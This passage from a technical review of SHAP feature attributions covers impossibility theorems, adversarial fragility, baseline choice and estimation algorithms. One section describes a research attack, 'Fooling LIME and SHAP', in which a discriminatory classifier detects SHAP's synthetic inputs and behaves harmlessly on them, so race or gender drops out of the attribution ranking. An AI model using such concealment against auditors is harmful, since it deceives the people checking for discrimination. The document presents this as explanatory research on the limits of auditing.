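The proof works by bending the model where the analyst isn't looking. With a single feature, completeness forces the SHAP value to be $f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. Let the input be $x=0$, let the background be −1 and 1 with equal weight, and consider two models:

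- The flat model outputs 0 up to $x=0.1$ and then falls in a straight line to −2 at $x=1$.
- The steep model outputs $5x$ between −0.1 and 0.1. It stays at −0.5 to the left of that range, and to the right it falls in a straight line to −1.5 at $x=1$.

Both models output 0 at the input and average −1 over the background, so both SHAP values are 1. Near the input, one model has a slope of 0 and the other a slope of 5. Raising the right-hand ends to 0 and 0.5 would make both SHAP values 0 without changing either model near the input. With more features, linearity allows the same change for each feature separately.

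Considering smaller changes to the input doesn't make SHAP more reliable, because SHAP values still depend on the same background. The slope at the input does measure the effect of a small enough change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small changes, a rule based on slopes can perfectly separate sensitive models from insensitive ones, while a rule based on SHAP or integrated gradients has no better guarantee than guessing.

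A worst-case theorem might depend on peculiar models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed a simple family, $f(x)=\alpha x^n-x$, with $\alpha$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose $n=2$, the input is $x=1$, and the background has an average of 0 for $x$ and 0.6 for $x^2$. When $\alpha=1$, the slope at the input is +1, so increasing $x$ raises the output, but the SHAP value is −0.6. The slope and the SHAP value have opposite signs for every $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. For the whole family, they show that the SHAP value has the wrong sign in at least a quarter of cases. They also found that SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all of their tests on trained networks.

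SHAP may still be useful despite the theorem. The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, and training doesn't pick models at random from that class, so someone who knows more about the trained network may be able to do better than this worst case. In a linear model, for example, dividing a nonzero SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean gives the slope exactly. The theorem also assumes that the analyst sees attributions for only one input, whereas a global ranking combines attributions for many. The proof covers the version of SHAP that fills in missing features independently of the known ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but leave it to future work.

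They recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. If there is a known limit on how steep the model can be, enough random trials will detect a sensitive feature with a probability as close to 1 as desired, without false alarms. In one example, they consider ten features that may change by 5% and ask whether this can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs of the model give a detection rate above 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this method is practical for a handful of features but not for all the pixels of a photograph.

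### Fragility spread over many inputs

With a photograph, a network may also be fragile to a direction rather than to any single feature. A direction here is a joint pattern of tiny changes, like those in the attack by Goodfellow and colleagues. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain how accurate networks can end up with such directions in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*.

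One of their theorems uses artificial data with $d$ inputs. They draw $d$ random columns of numbers and make each data point by adding or subtracting every column. The label is +1 if the last column was added and −1 if it was subtracted. Each column has length about $\sqrt d$, so points with different labels are far apart, and a classifier that picks the class of the nearest data point tolerates any perturbation up to a size proportional to $\sqrt d$.

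A linear network that outputs exactly +1 or −1 for all $2^d$ points has to ignore the other $d-1$ columns, so its weights must be perpendicular to all of them. In $d$ dimensions, this leaves only one possible direction. The last column is long, but its component in that direction is small, with a typical length of about 1 however large $d$ is. An attacker only has to cancel that component. The network is perfectly accurate, but the perturbation it can withstand is only about $1/\sqrt d$ times as large as the ideal classifier's. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression, because the network uses only a small part of the feature that separates the classes.

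With 784 inputs, as in an MNIST digit, $\sqrt d$ is 28. A perturbation of length 1 along the network's direction changes a typical input by about 1/28. Each input has a standard deviation of 28, so this change is little more than a thousandth of a standard deviation. To flip the prediction by changing only one typical input, the attacker would have to move it by about a full standard deviation.

A list of SHAP values for this network would help little. Each value is typically about 1 in size, and the positive and negative values nearly cancel, leaving a total of +1 or −1. Their order changes from one data point to the next, although the fragile direction is the same at every point. Even if an engineer froze the ten inputs with the largest weights, an attacker would need a perturbation only about 5% longer.

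For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues compare two routes from an input to the other class. The direct route leads to the nearest example of that class. The attacker's route follows the slope of the network's output. If the angle between them is $\theta$ and the slope has a similar size throughout, then

$$\text{length of attack}\approx\cos\theta\times\text{length of direct route}.$$

When $\cos\theta$ is 0.2, the attacker needs a fifth of the distance. On this account, fragility depends more on the slope's direction than on its size.

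The theory predicted the results of their small experiments well. They trained linear networks on the artificial data with $d=12$, and 20 of the 50 runs reached perfect training accuracy. In 18 of those 20, the weights pointed in nearly the predicted direction. For these 18, the theory predicted an average robustness of 0.33 times the ideal, and the measured average was 0.36.

No ideal classifier is available for real images, so Gao and colleagues estimated how much an image must change before a person would classify it differently. For MNIST, they erased part of the stroke of a 7 until the network classified it as a 1, and used half the distance between the two images as the estimate. On five images, the attack needed between 25% and 82% of that distance. For ImageNet, they used half the distance between photographs of English springers and photographs of Afghan hounds, and the attack needed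 only 6% to 8% of it. The ImageNet comparison is less convincing because the photographs also differ in pose and background, which makes the distance between them much larger than the difference between the breeds.

*An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) introduced compression as a hypothesis that, if correct, would make fragility unavoidable. Whether compression is the root cause remains open. Gao and colleagues leave more general data, architectures and training methods to future work, and a shorter version by Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

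Gao and colleagues also disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about non-robust features. In the artificial data, the network's direction looks like a non-robust feature because it predicts the label perfectly and a small perturbation reverses it. But it is a component of the last column, which is a robust feature when used whole. Gao and colleagues conclude that taking such patterns out of the training data could remove something a robust classifier needs.

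Fragile directions can also arise inside a network. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the structure that makes a network easy to compress, such as having a few neurons account for most of its computation, can create a small number of highly sensitive directions in its internal representation. Attackers can exploit these directions. Such a direction need not correspond to any single input, so a ranking of inputs can miss it even when every SHAP value is exact.

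## Choosing what replaces a missing feature

Even an exact SHAP value depends on which values the analyst chooses to replace the missing features. This choice determines what kind of change the SHAP value describes, so it is important when searching for fragile features.

### Three ways to fill the gaps

Let $S$ be the known features and $\bar S$ the missing ones. The simplest option is to take the missing values from a single reference input $b$, the baseline:

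$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S})-f(b).$$

Interventional SHAP takes them from random rows $X$ of the background data, whatever the known features are:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

This gives the same result as computing SHAP values for one baseline at a time and averaging over baselines drawn from the data, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out. Conditional SHAP, with the payoff that Lundberg and Lee originally defined, uses only values that are plausible given the known features:

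$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\big]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

Some papers call interventional SHAP "marginal" or "off-manifold", and conditional SHAP "observational" or "on-manifold". However, *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for a version in which the missing values follow the causal structure of the data.

A single baseline is easy to use but hard to justify. In an example by Chen and colleagues, a linear model takes height, weight and gender, and the baseline is all zeros. A man's gender has a SHAP value of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. A baseline of averages removes this discrepancy, but it represents someone half male and half female, and no row of the data has that value for gender.

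A feature that equals its baseline value always gets a SHAP value of zero. With a black baseline, the black pixels of an image get no credit, however strongly the network would respond if someone brightened them. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) discusses this as the zero-baseline insensitivity problem. The same property can be useful for explaining why a loan applicant was rejected. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age, so that all the credit goes to features the applicant could change.

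### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a network receives readings from two thermometers, A and B, that always agree. Both readings are in degrees above the long-run average, so both have a mean of 0. The network uses only A, so $f(a,b)=a$, and today both thermometers read 2. The expected outputs are:

| Known readings | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 2 |
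| B | 0 | 2 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 |

The two versions differ only when B alone is known. Interventional SHAP then draws A's reading from the background, where it averages 0, while conditional SHAP sets it to 2 because the thermometers always agree. Under interventional SHAP, A adds 2 in either order and B adds nothing, so the values are (2, 0). Under conditional SHAP, whichever reading comes first adds 2 and the other adds nothing, so the values are (1, 1).

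If a fault or an attacker changes only B's reading, the output stays at 2, but if only A's reading changes, the output changes with it. Interventional SHAP therefore suits perturbations that edit one input. If the room cools by a degree, both readings and the output fall by 1. Conditional SHAP suits this kind of change better because it credits every reading that moves with the output.

An even split is only one way to describe a change in the world. Bucur (2025) compares three ways of sharing credit when a model uses only one of two related inputs: all to the input the model uses, an even split, or all to the root cause. If B were a thermostat setting that determined the temperature at A, the last option would give (0, 2). *cc-Shapley* (2026) likewise argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context. An analyst who only cares about changes that affect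 both thermometers can avoid choosing a split by treating them as one player. Both versions of SHAP then give the pair a value of 2.

### Explaining the network or the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version. They distinguish a feature of the world, such as the room's temperature, from the number that someone feeds into the program. The output depends only on the numbers, and it is possible to change one number without changing the others. If $do(\cdot)$ means setting a variable by hand, then

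$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],$$

whatever causes what in the world outside. The right-hand side is the interventional payoff, apart from the constant. Lundberg and Lee sampled features independently only as an approximation to the conditional payoff. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation should have been the definition, and they warn other researchers against replacing it with a more accurate estimate of the conditional expectation.

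Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, set out to make exactly that replacement. For them, a coalition's payoff should be the best guess of $f(x)$ for someone who knows only $x_S$, and the conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. The difficulty is estimating it. If the features follow a joint normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the missing ones are also normal, with mean

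$$\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S).$$

For the thermometers, this raises A's expected reading from 0 to 2 once B is known to read 2. Aas and colleagues also propose one variant that lets each feature have its own distribution and another that weights background rows by how closely they match the known features. The weighting method worked well only when few features were known, so they combined it with the other methods, using those for larger coalitions.

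Neither side's experiment can show which definition is better, because each side measured errors against its own definition. Aas and colleagues simulated three correlated features and fitted a linear model. Once the correlation exceeded 0.05, Kernel SHAP, a widely used estimator that samples the missing features independently, was farther from the true conditional SHAP values than every alternative. Janzing and colleagues fitted linear models to smartphone motion data and measured errors against $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$, which is what interventional SHAP gives for a linear model.

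Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, offer a better reason to use conditional SHAP: it shows which features carry information about the label. As a model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones, its conditional payoff approaches $p(y\mid x_S)$, the probability of the label given the known features. They tested this on a model that predicts whether people have taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and divided the accuracy among the features with Shapley's rule. The shares agreed with the conditional SHAP values of the original model.

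That is useful for studying the data, but it limits what conditional SHAP can show about a network's weaknesses. Frye and colleagues note that two models with the same outputs on all realistic inputs have the same conditional SHAP values. The values would match even if one model failed under a tiny but unrealistic perturbation that the other withstood.

Conditional SHAP can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Sundararajan and Najmi consider $f=100x+y$ with a background of three equally likely rows, $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 while $x=1$ raises the output from 100 to 101. Yet the conditional SHAP value of $y$ falls from about 16 to about −8, because $x$ is always 1 in the background when $y=0$, but not when $y=1$. The interventional value rises by 1, from −0.67 to 0.33, which matches the coefficient of $y$.

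They also found practical problems. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP gave nonzero values to the other seven. The obvious way to estimate a conditional expectation is to average the model's output over the rows that match the known features. When the measurements are continuous, often only the patient's own row matches. Whichever feature enters first then accounts for the whole difference from the average, so all ten features get equal SHAP values. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Counting nearby values as matches helps, but the results depend on how near they have to be.

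*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice between the two versions a catch-22. One of its objections to conditional SHAP is that the values depend on which redundant features the analyst includes. Suppose the network adds thermometer A's reading of 2 to an independent humidity reading of 1.5, both measured from their averages. With these two features alone, A has a SHAP value of 2 and humidity has 1.5. If the analyst also includes the redundant thermometer B, which the network ignores, conditional SHAP gives 1 to each thermometer and 1.5 to humidity. Humidity now ranks first, although the network hasn't changed. Interventional SHAP gives 2 to A, 0 to B and 1.5 to humidity.

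Kumar and colleagues describe a remedy that averages only over orders in which causes enter before their effects. If A's reading caused B's, B's SHAP value would be 0 and A's would stay at 2. But the SHAP values then depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes, which they regard as a significant limitation in itself.

### Inputs that could not exist

The other half of the catch-22 is that interventional SHAP runs the network on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third feature is always the product of the other two. If the first two features are known to be 2 and 3, the third must be 6, but interventional SHAP might replace it with −1 from another row. The network was never trained on such inputs, but its outputs for them still affect the SHAP values.

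Frye and colleagues measured the resulting errors in a case where they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features followed the opposite value. An outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly, and a correct explanation of its output should have given those five features the largest SHAP values. Interventional SHAP got this wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. Interventional SHAP mixes features from different rows, which created new outliers that distorted its averages.

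Li and Ting go further and consider an explanation valid only if the data distribution supports it, which rules out mixed inputs. They accept that sampling methods such as SHAP's show how a model behaves over the whole input space, but see few practical uses for this. Finding fragile features is one such use, because attackers are not limited to realistic inputs. Still, randomly mixing two distant rows usually changes the input much more than any attack of interest would. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that restricts interventional values to the data manifold, the region where realistic inputs lie.

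Mixed inputs also make it possible to hide a feature. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when only the person's sex changed. The new network agreed with the old one on over 98.5% of the data, and conditional SHAP explained both networks similarly, but the interventional SHAP value for sex fell to zero. That zero would mislead an auditor looking for discrimination, because other features could carry the same information. It would not mislead someone worried about a wrong entry in the "sex" field, because the training had suppressed the effect of changing that field.

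Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, hid features on purpose. (LIME is another explanation method that alters inputs and watches the output.) They started with a biased classifier $f$ that used only race or only gender, and a harmless classifier $\psi$ that used one or two decoy features. They created mixed rows in the way SHAP does and trained a random forest to distinguish them from real ones. The combined classifier is

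$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if the detector classifies }x\text{ as real,}\\ \psi(x)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The combined classifier discriminates against real people but behaves harmlessly on mixed rows, which SHAP largely uses to compute its values. Slack and colleagues tested this attack on COMPAS data about the risk of reoffending, crime rates in American communities and German credit records. The middle columns of the table show how often the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in the SHAP ranking, and the last column shows how often the combined classifier agreed with the biased one on held-out data.

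| Dataset | Sensitive feature | One decoy | Two decoys | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 85% | not tried | 80% |

Two decoys worked less well because SHAP values must add up to the difference between the model's prediction and the average prediction. When no single feature explains that difference, SHAP divides it among several, so race ranked first more often.

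On the crime data, the attack's combined classifier gave a different prediction from the biased one a quarter of the time, so it failed to discriminate as intended in many cases. However, changing the background from 10 cluster centres to 5 or 15 did not weaken the attack, and an all-zeros background made it stronger. An engineer who examines their own network doesn't face deliberate deception, but the network's SHAP values can still reflect its behaviour on mixed rows more than on real ones.

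### Masking image regions and words

Images have so many pixels that analysts often divide them into regions and treat each region as a single feature. They must then choose what replaces a missing region. Black or grey patches can add edges that were not in the original image, while blurring leaves the broad shapes visible.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, propose a test based on interactions between features. The interaction of a set $S$ is the part of the output that appears only when every member of $S$ is present:

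$$U_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

A network might recognise a bird's head only when the forehead, eyes and beak are all visible, which means these three features interact. The effect of each interaction is split equally among its features, and a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. Masking a region should therefore remove every interaction that involves it and create no new ones.

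Ren and colleagues divided 20 MNIST digits and 20 CIFAR-10 photographs into 8-by-8 grids and hid random cells. They added up the strength of the interactions in the masked images, subtracted the strength found in white noise, and divided by the strength in the original images. Lower scores are better:

| Replacement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
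| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

No standard replacement did well on both datasets. Ren and colleagues designed the learned baseline's optimisation to suppress spurious interactions, so the baseline was likely to do well on their own test. Forty images are also a small sample.

One of their examples shows how much a poor baseline can matter. Let $f=(p-2)(q-3)$, with the input $p=3$, $q=4$. A baseline of $(2,3)$ sets both factors to zero, and each feature gets a SHAP value of 0.5. With a baseline of $(1,1)$, $p$ gets −1 and $q$ gets 0. At the input, the output has a slope of 1 with respect to each feature, so it is equally sensitive to small changes in either, but only the $(2,3)$ baseline gives them equal SHAP values.

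Text raises the same problem. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Deleting a token shifts the ones after it. A mask symbol keeps the positions, but many models weren't trained on one. Another language model can fill the gap with a likely word, which amounts to conditional sampling. But fluent text isn't necessarily neutral. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning. An analyst looking for fragile words doesn't need a neutral replacement and can use the changes that cause concern, such as typing errors or synonyms.

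### The background sets the size of the change

A SHAP value always compares the input with something else. Aas and colleagues give the example of a driver's predicted risk of crashing. SHAP values relative to all licence holders explain why this driver's predicted risk differs from the average. Using only similar drivers as the background would narrow the comparison, and features that all of them share would get little or no credit.

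Moving the background closer to the input brings SHAP closer to a measure of sensitivity. If the baseline is $b=x-\delta$ and the model is smooth near $x$, then

$$\phi_i\approx\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

for small $\delta$. Take the saturated model from earlier, $f=1-\text{ReLU}(1-a)+0.5\,b$, at $a=3$ and $b=0.4$. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, the SHAP values were 1 for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$, although a small change in $a$ has no effect. With a baseline of $(2.9,0.3)$, they are 0 and 0.05. Dividing by the step of 0.1 gives the slopes, 0 and 0.5.

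With a nearby background, the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also doesn't apply, because it requires some background data to lie farther away than the change in question. If the whole background lies within the range of interest, changing the model outside that range, as they do in their proof, has no effect on the SHAP values.

### Why symmetric noise gives zeros

A natural way to build a nearby background is to add random noise to the input. If the noise is symmetric, the method fails completely for a linear model. Let the background be $X=x+\eta$, where every component of the noise $\eta$ has mean zero. Then

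$$\phi_i=w_i\big(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i+\eta_i]\big)=-w_i\,\mathbb{E}[\eta_i]=0.$$

If you replace a missing feature with its current value plus symmetric noise, the increases and decreases cancel in a linear model. Every feature then gets a SHAP value of zero, however steep its slope, apart from sampling error if the background is a small random sample. In a curved model, the SHAP values may not be zero, but they still don't measure the slope. For $f=x^2$ and noise of ±0.1 with equal probability, the SHAP value is −0.01 at both $x=0$ and $x=100$, although the slope rises from 0 to 200.

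To stop the cancellation, an analyst can treat each noisy copy as a separate baseline, compute its SHAP values and average their absolute sizes. In the loan model, $f=3x_{\text{income}}+x_{\text{tenure}}-2x_{\text{debt}}$, noise of ±0.1 then gives 0.3 for income, 0.1 for tenure and 0.2 for debt, proportional to the sizes of the slopes. The analyst can also avoid cancellation by using baselines that all lie on one side of the input, an attacked copy of the input as the baseline, or a payoff that measures the size of the change in output but not its direction.

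### Logits, probabilities and loss

SHAP values depend on the scale used for a classifier's output. Frye and colleagues explain probabilities, Ren and colleagues use log-odds in part of their work, and Chen and colleagues note that the payoff can be the model's loss. A network usually computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. With two classes, a single logit $z$ is enough, and the probability of the positive class is $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the positive class is correct, the usual loss is $-\ln p$.

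Suppose that learning a feature's value raises the logit by 1 or 2, starting from different points:

| Change in logit | Change in probability | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | +0.002 | −0.002 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | +0.245 | −0.5 |
| −8 to −6 | +0.002 | −2.0 |

Only the change from −0.5 to 0.5 flips the prediction. It is the smallest of the three on the logit scale but by far the largest on the probability scale. Averaging SHAP values over many inputs on the probability scale therefore gives more weight to features that matter near the decision boundary. Logits are more informative for a single confident prediction, because the probability barely changes until the logit has moved a long way. Using SHAP to explain the loss requires the correct label and gives the most weight to confident mistakes, so it suits a study of which features cause errors.

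With more than two classes, explaining a single logit can be misleading. If a feature adds 2 to every class's logit, it has a SHAP value of 2 for the predicted class but cannot change the prediction. A better target is the margin, the predicted class's logit minus the largest other logit. The prediction flips when the margin falls below zero.

### Choices that suit a search for fragile features

For faults and attacks that edit inputs directly, the best starting point is interventional SHAP on the margin, with baselines no farther from the input than the perturbation budget. Such baselines also solve most of the problem with impossible inputs. If no feature of the baseline differs from the input by more than $\varepsilon$, then no feature of a mixed input does either, so an attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ could produce every input on which SHAP runs the network. Strange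 behavior on these inputs is therefore a weakness in the network rather than a flaw in the explanation.

A network may tolerate a rise in a feature but not a fall, so the baselines should lie on both sides of the input, and the SHAP values should be converted to absolute values before they are averaged. Features that the attacker can't reach should keep their actual values. If one fault would change several inputs together, such as two readings from the same sensor, it makes sense to treat those inputs as one player.

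Conditional SHAP is better for studying a change in the world, such as a heatwave that raises every thermometer's reading. The background should then consist of realistic inputs, and the analyst has to judge which features would change together. A high conditional value for a thermometer is a reason to check how the network handles hot days, but not to protect that thermometer from tampering.

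## Computing SHAP values and checking that the ranking repeats

SHAP values are exactly defined once an analyst chooses a payoff, but for most neural networks the analyst can only estimate them. Estimation error can put two features in the wrong order, so it is worth checking that a ranking repeats before interpreting it.

### Why exact computation takes $2^n$ evaluations

Shapley's formula uses the payoff of every coalition. Each of the $n$ features is either known or missing, so there are $2^n$ coalitions, which is 1,024 for 10 features and about a million for 20. With 100 background rows, interventional SHAP runs the network 100 times for each coalition, or about 100 million times for 20 features. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the number of coalitions has 237 digits.

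Chen and colleagues, who reviewed 24 algorithms for SHAP values, note that computing the values exactly is NP-hard in general, so probably no fast exact method works for every model. Linear models and decision trees have fast exact methods because their structure is simple. Ordinary neural networks have none, so analysts estimate the values instead.

We can use one small model to see how each estimator works and where it goes wrong. Image networks often contain max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs and a baseline of all zeros, and we want to explain its output when $a=5$, $b=4$ and the other inputs are zero. This is the quiz game with 98 players like C, so the exact SHAP values are 3 for $a$, 2 for $b$ and 0 for the rest.

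### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value but uses only some of the possible feature orders. The analyst starts from the baseline, draws a random order of the features and switches them to their actual values one at a time, rerunning the network after each switch. The change in output is that feature's contribution for that order. Averaging each feature's contributions over $m$ orders gives its estimated SHAP value.

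This method needs no access to the network's internals. It requires about $m\times n$ payoff evaluations, each with one run per baseline. The estimates always add up to the correct total and are right on average. Their error comes from the random choice of orders and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

In the max-pooling unit, $a$ adds 5 and $b$ adds 0 if $a$ comes first, while $a$ adds 1 and $b$ adds 4 if $b$ comes first. So $a$ leads $b$ by either 5 or −3 in any one order, with equal probability. This lead has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4, so its average over $m$ orders has a standard deviation of $4/\sqrt m$. It takes 64 orders, or about 6,400 runs of the network, to put the true lead of 1 two standard deviations above zero. $b$ outranks $a$ 17% of the time with 10 orders, about 2% with 64, and 0.6% with 100.

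In general, if the true gap between two features is $\Delta$ and the gap in a single order has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then

$$m\approx\left(\frac{2\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

If $b$ were 4.5, the SHAP values would be 2.75 and 2.25. The gap would be half as large, with a standard deviation of 4.5, and separating the features would take 324 orders.

The analyst can reduce the noise by following each random order with its reverse, so that $a$ comes before $b$ in exactly one of the two. The average contribution is then $(5+1)/2=3$ for $a$ and $(0+4)/2=2$ for $b$, so a single pair of orders gives the exact answer here. Pairing removes all the noise only if no interaction involves more than two features.

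Another improvement is to spend more evaluations on the features whose contributions vary most. In tests by Chen and colleagues, this adaptive approach converged fastest on a dataset with 280 features, probably because many features had almost no effect and needed few samples. With 10 or 79 features, a paired version of KernelSHAP converged fastest. All the models in these tests were tree ensembles. Researchers who rank thousands of neurons take the adaptive approach further with bandit sampling.

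### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. It looks for one number per feature such that adding up the numbers of the known features predicts each coalition's payoff as well as possible:

$$\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\;\sum_{0<|S|<n}\pi(S)\Big(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_i=v(N),$$

with the weights

$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

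Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and every coalition included, the regression gives exactly the Shapley values. If the max-pooling unit had only three inputs, every weight would be 1/3. The regression would then assign $a$ its Shapley value of 3, which is halfway between 5, its payoff alone, and 1, the amount it adds to the other two inputs.

With 16 features, a coalition of one feature has about 3,400 times the weight of a coalition of eight. Coalitions with only one feature known, or only one missing, show a single feature's effect most directly.

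In practice, KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to the weights and fits the regression to those. Like permutation sampling, it only has to run the network, once for each combination of a sampled coalition and a baseline. Its main source of error is the random choice of coalitions. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) repeated the estimation 250 times for one prediction of a person's income and found that almost all of the error was random variation between runs rather than consistent bias. The paper also derives a provably unbiased version, but recommends the original because its estimates vary much less.

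They showed how to estimate the uncertainty of the results and predict the number of samples required. Pairing each coalition with its complement, the set of features it leaves out, reduced the variation further. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP's results also depend on the payoff, and more samples cannot correct a poorly chosen one.

### DeepSHAP and expected gradients

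DeepSHAP is faster because it uses the network's internal structure. It extends DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards one layer at a time. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, explain how DeepLIFT's two rules relate to Shapley values. Consider a unit that computes a weighted sum $h(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i$ and outputs $g(h(x))$. For a baseline $b$, the Rescale rule gives input $i$ the credit

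$$\phi_i=\frac{g(h(x))-g(h(b))}{h(x)-h(b)}\;w_i\,(x_i-b_i).$$

The fraction is the average slope of $g$ between the baseline and the input, so the rule treats the curved part of the unit as a straight line. DeepSHAP repeats the calculation for each baseline and averages the results. The original 2017 version compared the input with a single average baseline, which is wrong for a non-linear network. For example, suppose $f=\text{ReLU}(x)$, the input is 1, and the baselines are −1 and 1. The average baseline is 0, which gives a SHAP value of 1. Using the baselines separately gives 1 and 0, which average to the correct value of 0.5.

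The method takes roughly one forward and one backward pass per baseline, regardless of the number of features, and it needs the network's weights and activations. With the same background data, it gives the same values every time, but its linear approximation can make those values wrong.

The max-pooling unit shows how large the error can be. The larger of $a$ and $b$ is $b+\text{ReLU}(a-b)$. As the input moves from the baseline to its actual value, $a-b$ rises from 0 to 1, and so does the output of the ReLU. The fraction is therefore 1. Feature $a$ gets 5, while $b$ gets 4 directly and −4 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. The exact values are 3 for $a$ and 2 for $b$.

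The RevealCancel rule groups a unit's positive and negative inputs and computes exact Shapley values for the two groups. The positive group contributes 5 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, which averages to 3. The negative group contributes 0 or −4, which averages to −2. So $a$ gets 3 and $b$ gets $4-2=2$, both correct. The rule takes more computation and is still an approximation in larger networks.

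Expected gradients also needs access to the network, but only to its slopes. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define it as

$$\phi_i^{\text{EG}}=\mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

where $x'$ is a random background input and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Each sample takes one gradient calculation, at a random point on the line between the background input and the input to explain. That calculation gives the slopes for all the features at once. Erion and colleagues used 100 samples for each image they explained.

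Expected gradients gives noisy results with too few samples, but even unlimited samples wouldn't generally give SHAP values, because it moves all the features together along a straight line, whereas SHAP switches them on one at a time. In the max-pooling unit, $a$ is the largest input all along the line from the baseline, so $a$ gets 5 and $b$ gets 0. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 tests with synthetic data, mostly by small margins, but those tests measured how well each method picked out important features, not how close it came to the SHAP values.

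All of these methods take the input, a model output to explain and some background data. They differ as follows:

| Method | Access | Main cost | Main source of error | Result for $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Outputs only | Orders × features × baselines | Random choice of orders | 3 and 2 with enough orders |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs only | Coalitions × baselines | Random choice of coalitions | 3 and 2 with enough coalitions |
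| DeepSHAP, Rescale rule | Weights and activations | Two passes per baseline | Straight-line approximation | 5 and 0 |
| Expected gradients | Gradients | One gradient per sample | Different target, plus sampling noise | 5 and 0 |

DeepSHAP and expected gradients are fast enough to run on thousands of inputs. Before relying on either method, an analyst should compare its results with KernelSHAP or permutation sampling on a few of those inputs.

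### The best recent estimators

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing works so well. They split the payoff into two parts. The odd part is

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2},$$

and the even part is the same expression with a plus sign. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. Evaluating each coalition together with its complement separates the two, so the even part no longer adds noise.

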